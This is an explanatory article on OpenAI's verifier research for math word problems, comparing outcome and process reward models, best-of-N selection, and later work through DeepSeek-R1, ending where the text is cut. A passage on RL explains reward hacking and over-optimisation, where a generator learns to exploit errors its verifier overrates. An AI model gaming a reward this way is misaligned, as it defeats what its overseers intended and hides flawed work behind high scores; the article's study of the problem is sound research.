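# John Schulman on Verifiers and Process Supervision for Mathematical Reasoning

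## What is a verifier, and what did the 2021 paper show?

A verifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. In work on mathematics, a language model usually writes many solutions to the same problem, and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, co-wrote two OpenAI papers on the technique. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained verifiers on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used human labels for each step of a solution, and argued that this gave better verifiers and was safer.

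### Schulman and his place on the two papers

Schulman helped found OpenAI in December 2015 and led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke, who interviewed him for the University of California, Berkeley, where he earned his doctorate. He later spent a short time at Anthropic before leaving for Mira Murati's startup, Thinking Machines, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*. Patel (2026) introduced him as the company's chief scientist in September 2026, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Patel asked for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036, and one of the bottlenecks Schulman named was that models "can't check themselves well enough".

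Schulman is listed last of twelve authors on the 2021 paper, where asterisks mark Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju as equal contributors. He is eighth of ten on the 2023 paper and is not among the four marked as primary authors (Hunter Lightman, Kosaraju, Yura Burda and Cobbe). OpenAI's web announcement of the 2021 work lists only Cobbe, Kosaraju and Schulman as authors, and thanks the other nine as co-authors of the paper. This may mean that Schulman did more of the 2021 work than his place in the list suggests, or only that he helped write the announcement. Neither paper appears to state who did what, so the claims in both belong to the group.

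### The basic terms

Cobbe and colleagues include this problem among their examples. A kennel has 3 German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and 2 bulldogs, which each eat 3. How much food do the dogs need for a week? The German Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day and the bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6, so together they need 21 kilograms a day, or 147 a week. One version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, multiplied 5 by 7 and 2 by 7, added the results and answered 49.

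The language model that writes solutions like these is called the generator, and the steps it writes before the answer are its chain of thought. The verifier takes the problem and a solution and outputs a number between 0 and 1, estimating the chance that the solution is correct.

A verifier can be trained with outcome supervision or process supervision. Outcome supervision labels a solution by its final result alone, so a solution that ends in 147 is labeled "correct" and one that ends in 49 is labeled "incorrect". Process supervision labels each step. In the solution that ends in 49, a human marker would reject the first line, which allows food for only one German Shepherd. A verifier trained with outcome supervision is called an outcome reward model (ORM), and one trained with process supervision is called a process reward model (PRM). Cobbe and colleagues trained an ORM, though they did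 not use these names, and Lightman and colleagues trained their own ORMs with nearly the same recipe.

Best-of-N is the procedure that puts a verifier to use. The generator writes N solutions y₁, …, y_N to a problem q, the verifier gives each a score v, and the system returns the solution with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} v(q, y_i)$$

### GSM8K and the case for checking

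In 2021 the largest language models still failed at word problems that a bright middle school student can solve. They wrote a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and could not correct their mistakes, so one early error could ruin the rest of the solution. Cobbe and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 models of several sizes (trained them further on example solutions) and found that accuracy improved with size, but too slowly. Extending the trend gave an admittedly naive estimate that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, more than 50,000 times the 175 billion in the largest GPT-3 model. The group therefore looked for another approach. A model that usually fails at a problem may still solve it sometimes, and recognising a good solution ought to be easier than producing one.

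To test this, they built GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade school math problems, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Contractors wrote the problems, sometimes starting from suggestions generated by GPT-3, and wrote solutions that explained the working in ordinary English. The group wanted problems that did not share a template, since a model can do well on near-copies of its training problems without having learnt much.

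Other contractors then solved every problem again, and the group repaired or threw out those where the answers disagreed. A further check on a smaller subset still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems, which the group took as its estimate of the share with serious errors. That estimate was probably too low, because Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, put the share of flawed questions at about 5%. One of their examples is inconsistent about the number of stalls of cows, giving it first as ten and later as twenty.

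### How the 2021 method works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Finetune a GPT-3 model on the training problems for 2 epochs, that is, two passes through the data. This model is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions from the generator for each training problem, with enough randomness that they differ from one another.
3. Label each solution "correct" if its final answer matches the known answer, and "incorrect" if it does not. With 7,500 problems this makes 750,000 labelled solutions, and nobody has to read any of them.
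4. Train a second model, the verifier, on the labelled solutions for one epoch.
5. For each test problem, sample 100 new solutions, score them with the verifier and return the one that ranks highest.

The training in step 1 is deliberately short. When the group trained a 6-billion-parameter generator for up to 100 epochs, its accuracy with a single guess kept rising more or less throughout, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. The model had become overconfident, and its samples covered fewer of the possible approaches. This seriously hurts best-of-N, because the verifier can only pick a correct solution if the generator has written one.

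The generator also has to write out its steps before giving an answer. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of problems when finetuned to write the steps first, but only 5.2% when finetuned to give the answer directly. Even with the steps written out, arithmetic mistakes were common, so the group gave every model a calculator. Whenever the generator writes a calculation in a special notation, a small program fills in the result.

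The verifier starts as a copy of the generator and adds only two parameters. These convert the number that the network already computes for one reserved token in its vocabulary into a score by rescaling it. While learning to score solutions, the verifier is still trained to predict the next token of human-written solutions, and the group found that this improved its scoring. They kept the generator and verifier as separate models to limit the generator's training, though they thought a single model could in principle do both jobs.

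### The loss at each token

By default, the group used a "token-level" verifier, which gives a score after every token of a solution. Every token in a solution has the same training target, which is 1 if the solution ends in the right answer and 0 if it does not. The group also tried a "solution-level" verifier, which gives a single score at the end.

Take a solution with tokens y₁, …, y_T and write c for its label, either 1 or 0. Let v_t be the verifier's score after it has processed the problem and the first t tokens. The loss that training reduces is the mean squared error,

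$$L_{\text{verifier}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (v_t - c)^2$$

and the group added the ordinary next-token loss to it without weighting either. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy, another standard loss, made almost no difference.

It may seem odd to give the opening words of a solution the same label as the whole. The opening words of a failed solution are often fine, and many successful solutions begin in exactly the same way. But this is what makes the verifier a value function, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate, made partway through a task, of the chance that it will end in success. Suppose that a fraction p of the generator's solutions that begin with a certain passage go on to reach the right answer. The verifier has to give that passage one score v, and its expected loss there is

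$$p(v-1)^2 + (1-p)v^2$$

The derivative with respect to v is 2(v − p), so the loss is smallest at v = p. If 30 of 100 solutions with the same opening reach the correct answer, the best score for that opening is 0.3. A perfectly trained verifier's score at each token would therefore equal the probability that the generator reaches the correct answer from there.

Cobbe and colleagues show this happening in a few hand-picked examples scored by a 175-billion-parameter verifier. In one, Howard starts with 100 dollars and spends 8 on Monday, 16 on Tuesday and 64 on Wednesday. The generator works out the three amounts correctly, then subtracts only the 64 and concludes he has 36 dollars left. The verifier's score declines as the solution goes on, then drops sharply at the incorrect subtraction.

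However, a value reflects how likely the generator is to reach the right answer from that point, not whether the latest step is correct. A correct step can score low if the generator usually gets the following steps wrong, and a faulty step can still get a fair score if the generator often reaches the right answer anyway. The step labels in the 2023 paper instead record whether each step is acceptable.

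### What the experiments found

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size solved slightly more test problems than a finetuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as similar to that from a 30-fold increase in model size.

This claim is only about accuracy. If computation per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters, writing 100 solutions with the small model takes about 3.4 times as much computation as writing one with the large model, and scoring them roughly doubles that. The method avoids the computation needed to train a much larger model, but each problem it answers uses up some of that saving.

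OpenAI also gave some of the problems to a small sample of children aged 9 to 12. The children scored 60%, and OpenAI's system scored 55% on the same problems. GSM8K has since become too easy to separate the best models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) counts it among the benchmarks where top scores have passed 90%, and *GSM8K reports 99.0 for all three models* (Wikiel, 2026) lists 99.0% for o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

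With few training problems, verifiers brought no benefit over finetuning, which the group attributes to memorisation. Each training problem appears with 100 solutions, and it is easier for a verifier to memorise that the answer to the kennel problem is 147 than to learn to recognise sound working. With more problems, the verifiers outperformed finetuning, and the 175-billion-parameter verifier needed fewer problems to do so than the 6-billion-parameter one. Extra data also improved results more with verifiers than with finetuning, so the group concluded that verification scales better with data. The evidence for the largest verifier comes from a single training run.

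Memorisation probably also explains much of the difference between token-level and solution-level verifiers. The token-level verifier learnt more slowly, since predicting success from half a solution is harder and noisier, but it ended up ahead and was still improving late in training, when the solution-level verifier had begun to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that scoring every token pushes the model to assess the reasoning throughout. A later experiment in the same paper makes that explanation less compelling. It added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training. The solution-level verifier then did about as well as the token-level one, so the token-level verifier's advantage may have come mainly from being harder to overfit, and less from closer attention to the steps.

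The group also varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification remained very effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. In practice, this means that checking solutions can take relatively little compute. The result also led the group to suspect that the verifier often relies on fairly coarse cues to tell good solutions from bad, rather than checking them thoroughly. However, a large generator also produces more correct solutions to choose from, which makes any verifier look better, so the result does not settle the point. Coarse cues would still explain both of the weaknesses the group reported.

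### False positives in the labels

The labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning goes into the training data as an example of correct work. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge these false positives but give no figure for how common they are.

In one of the paper's examples, Elizabeth buys 3 packs of beads and Margaret buys 7, each pack holds 20 beads, and the problem is to find how many more beads one sister has than the other. The generator finds a difference of minus 4 packs, drops the minus sign and concludes that Elizabeth has 80 more beads than Margaret. Margaret has more, but the number is right, so the automatic grader marks the solution correct. The verifier gives it a low score. The authors think the low score is right, but it counts as a mistake under the labels they used for training.

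So a verifier can sometimes be more accurate than its labels. One hand-picked case doesn't show how often that happens, and training works against it, because the loss falls whenever the verifier gives a false positive a higher score. More data of the same kind doesn't help, since it contains the same error. The remedy in the 2023 paper was to have people label the steps.

### Accuracy falls when the search is too wide

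The second weakness was that generating too many solutions per test problem reduced accuracy. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of solutions increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that get very high scores, which are more likely to turn up when more solutions are generated.

One of the paper's examples is a solution of this sort. A gold jewel costs four fifths as much as a diamond one, a silver jewel costs 400 dollars less than the gold one, and the diamond jewel costs 2,000 dollars. The generator subtracts the 400 dollars from the price of the diamond jewel instead of the gold one, and gets a total of 5,200 dollars for the three rather than 4,800. The verifier passed the solution, in which every line looks competent.

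A simple model shows why more samples can hurt. Suppose that each sample is correct with probability p, and that with a small probability f it is a wrong solution that outscores every correct one. Suppose also that the verifier ranks everything else properly. Best-of-N then succeeds when the N samples include at least one correct solution and none of the misleading ones, which has probability

$$(1-f)^N - (1-p-f)^N$$

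With p at 5% and f at one in a thousand, the figures are as follows.

| Samples (N) | Chance of at least one correct solution | Chance of at least one misleading solution | Chance that best-of-N succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 90% |
| 400 | nearly 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 3,200 | nearly 100% | 96% | 4% |

The values of p and f are invented, and real problems differ widely in both, so only the shape of the curve generalizes. Drawing more samples stops helping once they almost certainly include a correct solution, but the risk keeps growing because each new sample is another chance for the verifier to make an error.

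The group used 100 samples in most experiments, which captured most of the benefit with a moderate amount of computation. They also found that choosing the most common final answer among the highest-scoring solutions could improve on using the top solution alone. This vote worked best among the top 3 to 5 solutions when there were 100 samples, and among about the top 30 when there were 3,200. Voting presumably helps because one misleading solution can no longer determine the answer alone, though it offers little protection when several share the same wrong answer.

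The fall in accuracy was not limited to GSM8K or GPT-3, as Lightman and colleagues saw a slight decline of the same kind in their ORM on the easiest problems of a harder benchmark. In 2022, Schulman published a study with Leo Gao and Jacob Hilton of the wider problem of over-optimisation, in which a system trained to score well with a reward model ends up doing worse at what people wanted from it. Best-of-N only selects among solutions the generator would have written anyway, but reinforcement learning changes the generator itself so that high-scoring solutions become more common. Any errors in the verifier therefore shape what the generator learns to write.

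## Does marking every step train a better verifier than marking the answer?

A program can easily check a final answer, but marking each step takes a person who can follow the mathematics. Process supervision is therefore worth the extra work only if it produces a noticeably better verifier. The first thorough comparison, published a year after GSM8K, found little difference in how often the answers were right.

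### DeepMind's comparison on GSM8K

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compares the two kinds of supervision using a language model with 70 billion parameters. It reports two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of test problems the system answers wrongly. The reasoning error rate is the share of correctly answered problems where human markers find at least one mistake in the working, so it measures how common false positives are.

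In one of their examples, the generator correctly works out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by 2, which happens to give the right total for 2 days.

| Training of the generator | Method of choosing among 96 samples | Final-answer errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions, kept if the answer was right | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
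| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Majority vote returns the most common final answer. The first two rows compare ways of training the generator, and the group counted imitation of human-written solutions as process supervision because it covers every step. Both methods produced about equally good final answers, but the generator trained on final answers alone made many more reasoning mistakes.

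The last two rows compare the two verifiers. The PRM does better than the ORM on final answers by 0.7 percentage points, or about 9 of the 1,319 test problems. It also does slightly better on reasoning, but that measurement is noisy. Markers checked 200 solutions per system, and the ORM's reasoning error rate ranges from 0.6% if two markers must agree on a mistake to 8.3% if one is enough.

The ORM's scores at each step agreed 85% of the time with human judgements of whether the steps so far were correct, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to learn what a correct step looks like than to work out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

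### How OpenAI collected its labels

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, many more step labels and harder problems from MATH, a set of 12,500 problems at high school competition level. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), lists Schulman as a contributor but not as one of the seven authors.

The generator was a version of GPT-4 trained only to predict text, without human feedback. The group trained it further on mathematical text, then briefly on its own correct solutions so that it would write one step per line. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the paper, Lightman (2023) described the labellers as largely PhD students in mathematics and physics who wanted work similar to a teaching assistant's. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference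 solution, because the group did not want to steer them towards one method.

Labellers gave each step one of three marks:

- **Positive:** the step is correct, reasonable and makes progress.
- **Neutral:** the step is ambiguous, for example because it is technically valid but a poor idea.
- **Negative:** the step is wrong or unreasonable.

In nearly all of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This kept the cost down and simplified the comparison with outcome supervision. Both kinds of supervision provide the same information about a correct solution, that every step is fine. When a solution is incorrect, both show that it contains a mistake, but only process supervision also shows where the first one is.

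The group did not want to spend labellers' time on obvious errors. In each of ten rounds, they had the generator write many solutions to each problem, ranked them with the best PRM so far, and sent labellers the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong final answers. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, so labelling that step should improve the PRM. They retrained the PRM after each round. Choosing training examples this way is called active learning.

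The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. About 14% of the solutions reach the right answer, though 73% of the labelled steps are correct. To get enough problems, the group moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set and kept 500 for testing.

### From step scores to a single score

After each step, the PRM outputs a probability that the step is correct. Best-of-N needs one number per solution, so Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities. For a solution with T steps and step probabilities p₁, …, p_T, the score is

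$$v = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

They interpret this as the probability that every step is correct, which fits the labelling because a PRM trained only up to the first mistake learns the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were.

Multiplying the step scores penalises longer solutions. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, and twenty steps at 0.98 each give 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so the product ranks the shorter solution higher even though the PRM gives every step of the longer one a higher score. Taking the minimum step score instead would rank the longer solution higher, by 0.98 to 0.95. Lightman and colleagues tried both rules and found little difference in accuracy.

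If the probabilities are accurate, the penalty is fair, since twenty steps offer more chances to go wrong. But small errors in the probabilities also build up. If all twenty steps are plainly correct and the PRM gives each one 0.98, the solution loses a third of its score. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. Under certain assumptions about the errors at each step, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays within a fixed bound.

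The best rule for combining step scores also depends on how the PRM's training data was labeled. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human labels, while the last step's score worked better for PRMs trained on automatic estimates of how often the generator succeeds from each step. Those estimates are a value function, like the 2021 verifier's scores, so the last one already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly.

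### The results with GPT-4

The group generated 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems and had each method choose one. The PRM chose correctly for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM for 72.4%, and majority vote for 69.6%. The PRM beat the ORM at every number of solutions sampled, and its lead widened as the number grew, which suggests that it was less likely to choose a convincing but wrong solution.

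GPT-4 may have seen some MATH problems during training, because people discuss them online. So Lightman and colleagues also tested the verifiers on 234 questions from exams that came out after the training data was collected, with 100 samples per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
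| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

AP exams are American tests of introductory university material for high school students, and the AMC is a mathematics competition. The PRM scored highest on all four exams. The ORM did worse than majority vote on every AP exam and beat it overall only because of the AMC questions. Each exam had few questions, but the pattern suggests that the ORM's ability to recognize good solutions carried over less well to unfamiliar subjects.

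These results do not prove that step labels caused the difference, because the two verifiers also trained on different solutions. The PRM used PRM800K, which contains many convincing mistakes. The ORM used 100 ordinary samples per problem, a set that did not overlap with PRM800K and was more than ten times as large. The group thought that training an ORM on PRM800K alone would be a poor test, since so few of its solutions are correct, and adding PRM800K-style solutions to the ORM's own data did not help. Each verifier was the group's best attempt with one kind of supervision. Lightman said the cost of labelling meant they "only got one go" at the full process.

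### Isolating the effect of step labels

To compare the two kinds of supervision directly, Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller verifiers, starting from models that had used roughly 200 times less computation in pretraining. Human labels for all of these experiments would have cost too much, so the large PRM acted as the labeller. The group sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

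1. Process supervision: the large PRM judges each step.
2. Outcome supervision from the large PRM: each solution gets a single label, based on whether the PRM accepts its reasoning.
3. Outcome supervision from the answer key: each solution gets a single label, based on whether its final answer is right.

They trained verifiers on each set of labels and tested them with best-of-500 selection. Process supervision did best at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large PRM also worked noticeably better than those from the answer key, presumably because the large PRM rejects many of the false positives that the answer key accepts.

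Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's labels a fairer outcome baseline than the answer key, because false positives are arguably more of a problem in MATH than in many other domains, but they invite readers to decide for themselves. The right baseline depends on the question. For someone deciding whether to hire labellers when an answer key is available, it is the answer key, and process supervision wins by more. For someone asking whether it helps to know where a mistake is, the large PRM's labels are better, because they remove most of the false positives and leave location as the main difference. Those labels are expensive, though, because the group needed hundreds of thousands of human step labels to build the large PRM.

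The small-scale experiment used a large PRM as the labeller, so it may overstate how much step labels from people would help. A PRM's judgements are probably more consistent than those of a large group of people, and easier for a smaller PRM to imitate. Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the labels in PRM800K and found that an ordinary PRM's performance was highly sensitive to these errors. The experiment is not circular, however, because the final test used MATH's own answers and not the large PRM's judgements.

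### How much active learning saved

The group used the same set-up to measure the benefit of active learning. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions per problem. Of the solutions they selected for labelling, 80% were the most convincing with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. Judging by the slopes of the trend lines, this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

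In his talk, Lightman described the same result as "a little bit better, but not a lot better". Both descriptions can be fair because accuracy rises slowly as the number of labels grows, so even a modest improvement is equivalent to adding many labels.

The experiment did not confirm the benefit of retraining the selecting model between rounds, as the group had done for PRM800K. Training became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the final verifiers were no better. The method also needs an answer key to find wrong solutions, so it would have to change for proofs or other work without a checkable answer.

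### Credit assignment

Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's success to easier credit assignment, which means working out which parts of an attempt caused its result. When a solution fails, an ORM's training label doesn't show where the mistake is, so the ORM has to infer it. This is especially difficult on hard problems, because most solutions contain a mistake somewhere and one more "incorrect" label adds little information.

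Information theory gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose 90% of the solutions to a hard problem are wrong. Learning that a particular one is wrong provides log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits of information. If that solution has ten steps, and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, learning which step contains it provides another log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits. The figures are invented, but they show why one solution with every step marked could be as useful as many with only the answer marked.

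The small-scale results fit this explanation, since process supervision still did better after the group had removed most of the false positives. They do not rule out an ORM catching up, and Lightman said that the part of the gap due to more detailed feedback "maybe could be closed with a lot more data".

There is some theoretical support for that. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied reinforcement learning from records that give only the total reward for each attempt. Their method fits a reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the known totals. For n attempts of H steps each, they proved that the error in predicting how well a given policy (a way of choosing steps) will do is at most proportional to

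$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here C measures how well the recorded attempts cover the steps the policy would take, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms people use, not from a basic shortage of information in the outcomes.

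This result weakens the credit-assignment argument less than it may seem to. When the number of steps doubles, n must grow eightfold to keep the bound the same. The theorem ignores factors of this size, so even if it is true, step labels could still save a great deal of data in practice. It also assumes good coverage, which is hard to guarantee when a language model can write an enormous number of different solutions.

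### Why did DeepMind find no gap?

Lightman and colleagues think the two papers agree once you account for the amount of supervision. In their small-scale experiment, a little process supervision gave results similar to a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision outperformed outcome supervision as the number of labelled solutions grew. DeepMind trained its PRM on step labels for only 1,560 solutions, and its ORM on roughly 680,000 solutions, 96 per problem.

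This is plausible, but those numbers don't give a clean comparison. DeepMind had so few step labels that it started its PRM from the ORM's parameters, so the experiment compared an ORM with the same ORM after a little training on step labels. When Lightman and colleagues say that DeepMind's process supervision matched outcome supervision with less data, they leave out the outcome data that had already trained those parameters.

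Another explanation, suggested by Uesato and colleagues' own results, is that their ORM had already learnt to judge steps from final answers, so additional step labels added little. That is more likely on GSM8K, where solutions are short and simple, than on MATH. The two explanations could both be true. Training a PRM on GSM8K with far more step labels would distinguish them, but neither group did this.

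### Later tests

Lee and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training both kinds of verifier from the same base models. When trained on PRM800K's human labels, PRMs chose better solutions than ORMs on both GSM8K and MATH. This supports the 2023 finding and suggests that the advantage can extend to easier problems. However, Lightman and colleagues considered PRM800K alone unsuitable for training an ORM, so the test may have put the ORMs at a disadvantage.

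The advantage disappeared when Lee and colleagues moved to a benchmark covering 14 subjects, including law and health. The ordinary PRM and ORM performed about equally well, and the best verifier overall was an ORM that writes out an assessment of a solution before giving a verdict. The step labels came from another language model, so the result is stronger evidence of the limits of cheap, automated labels than of the limits of process supervision.

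Lee and colleagues also blame the way PRMs treat everything after a mistake as wrong. About 15% of the solutions in a human-marked mathematics benchmark contained a mistake but still reached the right answer, and PRMs did especially badly at predicting that those answers were right. Some of these solutions corrected the mistake, and a good verifier should accept them. Others are presumably false positives, which a PRM is supposed to reject. A test that checks only final answers penalises the PRM for rejecting either kind.

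Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested separately how well a PRM chooses answers and how well it finds mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and had it choose among eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks. It averaged 64.9%, below the 66.2% for majority vote. But it was much better at finding the first mistake in a solution than PRMs trained on larger sets of automatic labels, scoring 56.5 out of 100 compared with about 40. It may have done poorly at choosing answers partly because PRM800K contains only GPT-4's solutions, while the solutions in this test came from a different model.

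Their 72-billion-parameter verifiers differed even more at finding mistakes, where the ORM scored 38.9 and the PRM 78.3, although they chose correct answers at nearly the same rate (68.9% for the ORM and 69.3% for the PRM). The mistake-finding comparison favors the PRM, because the ORM was built to score complete solutions and had to judge partial ones. Even so, one verifier can be nearly as good as another at choosing answers and much worse at locating errors, and the best-of-N tests in the 2023 paper measure only how well a verifier chooses answers.

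## Does the advantage hold when the problem-solving model itself is trained?

Lightman and colleagues tested their verifiers only by having them choose among solutions from a fixed generator. They called training the generator with reinforcement learning (RL) a natural next step but deliberately left it out. A PRM's scores can serve as the reward in RL, so a more accurate PRM ought to produce a better generator. In later experiments, PRMs improved generators in some settings, but the results depended heavily on how researchers used the scores, and DeepSeek's R1 model reached high accuracy without a PRM.

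### Why RL is a harder test

Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged, so a rare kind of mistake does little harm even if the verifier overrates it. Suppose one solution in a million contains such a mistake. A set of 1,860 samples, the number Lightman and colleagues drew for each problem, would include one about 0.2% of the time. But if RL rewarded the mistake and each update doubled its odds, about half of the generator's solutions would contain it after 20 updates. Researchers call this reward hacking. Because of it, a PRM can look reliable in best-of-N and still fail as a reward.

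RL also makes human labels harder to rely on, because the generator's solutions change during training and gradually stop resembling the ones people labeled at the start.

### Labelling steps automatically

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human markers with a language model. To label a step, the model completes the solution eight times from that point, and a program checks the final answers. The "soft" label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. The "hard" label is 1 if any of them does, and 0 otherwise.

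A solution to the kennel problem might begin by allowing food for only one German Shepherd. If three of the eight completions correct the mistake and reach 147, the soft label is 3/8 and the hard label is 1, although the step is wrong. The opposite error happens on difficult problems. If completions from a correct step succeed only 10% of the time, all eight fail with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, and the hard label then marks the correct step as wrong. Like the 2021 verifier's scores, both labels estimate eventual success rather than whether the step is correct. They also depend on which model writes the completions.

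The group then used the resulting PRM to train two 7-billion-parameter generators with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that Schulman and colleagues had introduced in 2017. One version of the training gave a reward from the PRM after every step, and the other gave a single reward from an ORM at the end.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
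|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| RL with the ORM | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| RL with the PRM | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The PRM did better in all four comparisons, by between 0.8 and 2.4 percentage points. Both verifiers got their labels from the same answer keys, so the result supports more frequent feedback but isn't evidence about human judgement of steps. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, rewarding the generator directly whenever its answer matches the key, without an ORM.

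### What the automatic labels miss

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the source of the labels matters. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, by completing them from each step and by asking a 72-billion-parameter language model to judge each step. They compared PRMs trained on these labels with the one they had trained on PRM800K's human labels.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | Finding mistakes, GSM8K | Finding mistakes, Omni-MATH | Finding mistakes, average of four sets |
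|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Humans | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Ranking the PRMs by how well they choose answers gives the reverse of ranking them by their average score for finding mistakes. The mistake-finding score combines how often a PRM locates the first mistake in a flawed solution with how often it passes a correct one. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the PRM trained on completions located 12% of first mistakes and passed 54% of correct solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels located 30% and passed 86%.

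One would expect this pattern if the automatic labels measure eventual success. On easy problems, a model can usually finish correctly from a correct step, so success and correctness are nearly the same, but on hard problems it can often fail even after a correct step. The human labels did well on Omni-MATH even though they covered only problems from MATH.

The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s published data was particularly prone to false positives. Averaged over four problem sets, it found the error in only 3.8% of flawed solutions with correct answers, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels. Training a generator with the first PRM would do little to discourage such solutions, though this is an inference because the group did not test its PRMs in RL.

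To fix this, they kept only the solutions where the completions and the language-model judge agreed on where the first mistake was. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet a PRM trained on the rest found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The group's final 7-billion-parameter PRM, which used this filter, scored 73.5 on average.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded only final answers

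*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The company started from a model trained only to predict text and gave it no example solutions to imitate. In mathematics, it rewarded the model for matching the known final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

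The RL algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler alternative to PPO. PPO normally trains a value function alongside the generator to judge whether an attempt went better than expected. GRPO instead compares each attempt with others at the same problem. For G solutions with rewards r₁, …, r_G, each solution gets an "advantage" of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

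Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions per problem. If 4 are right and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal about correctness.

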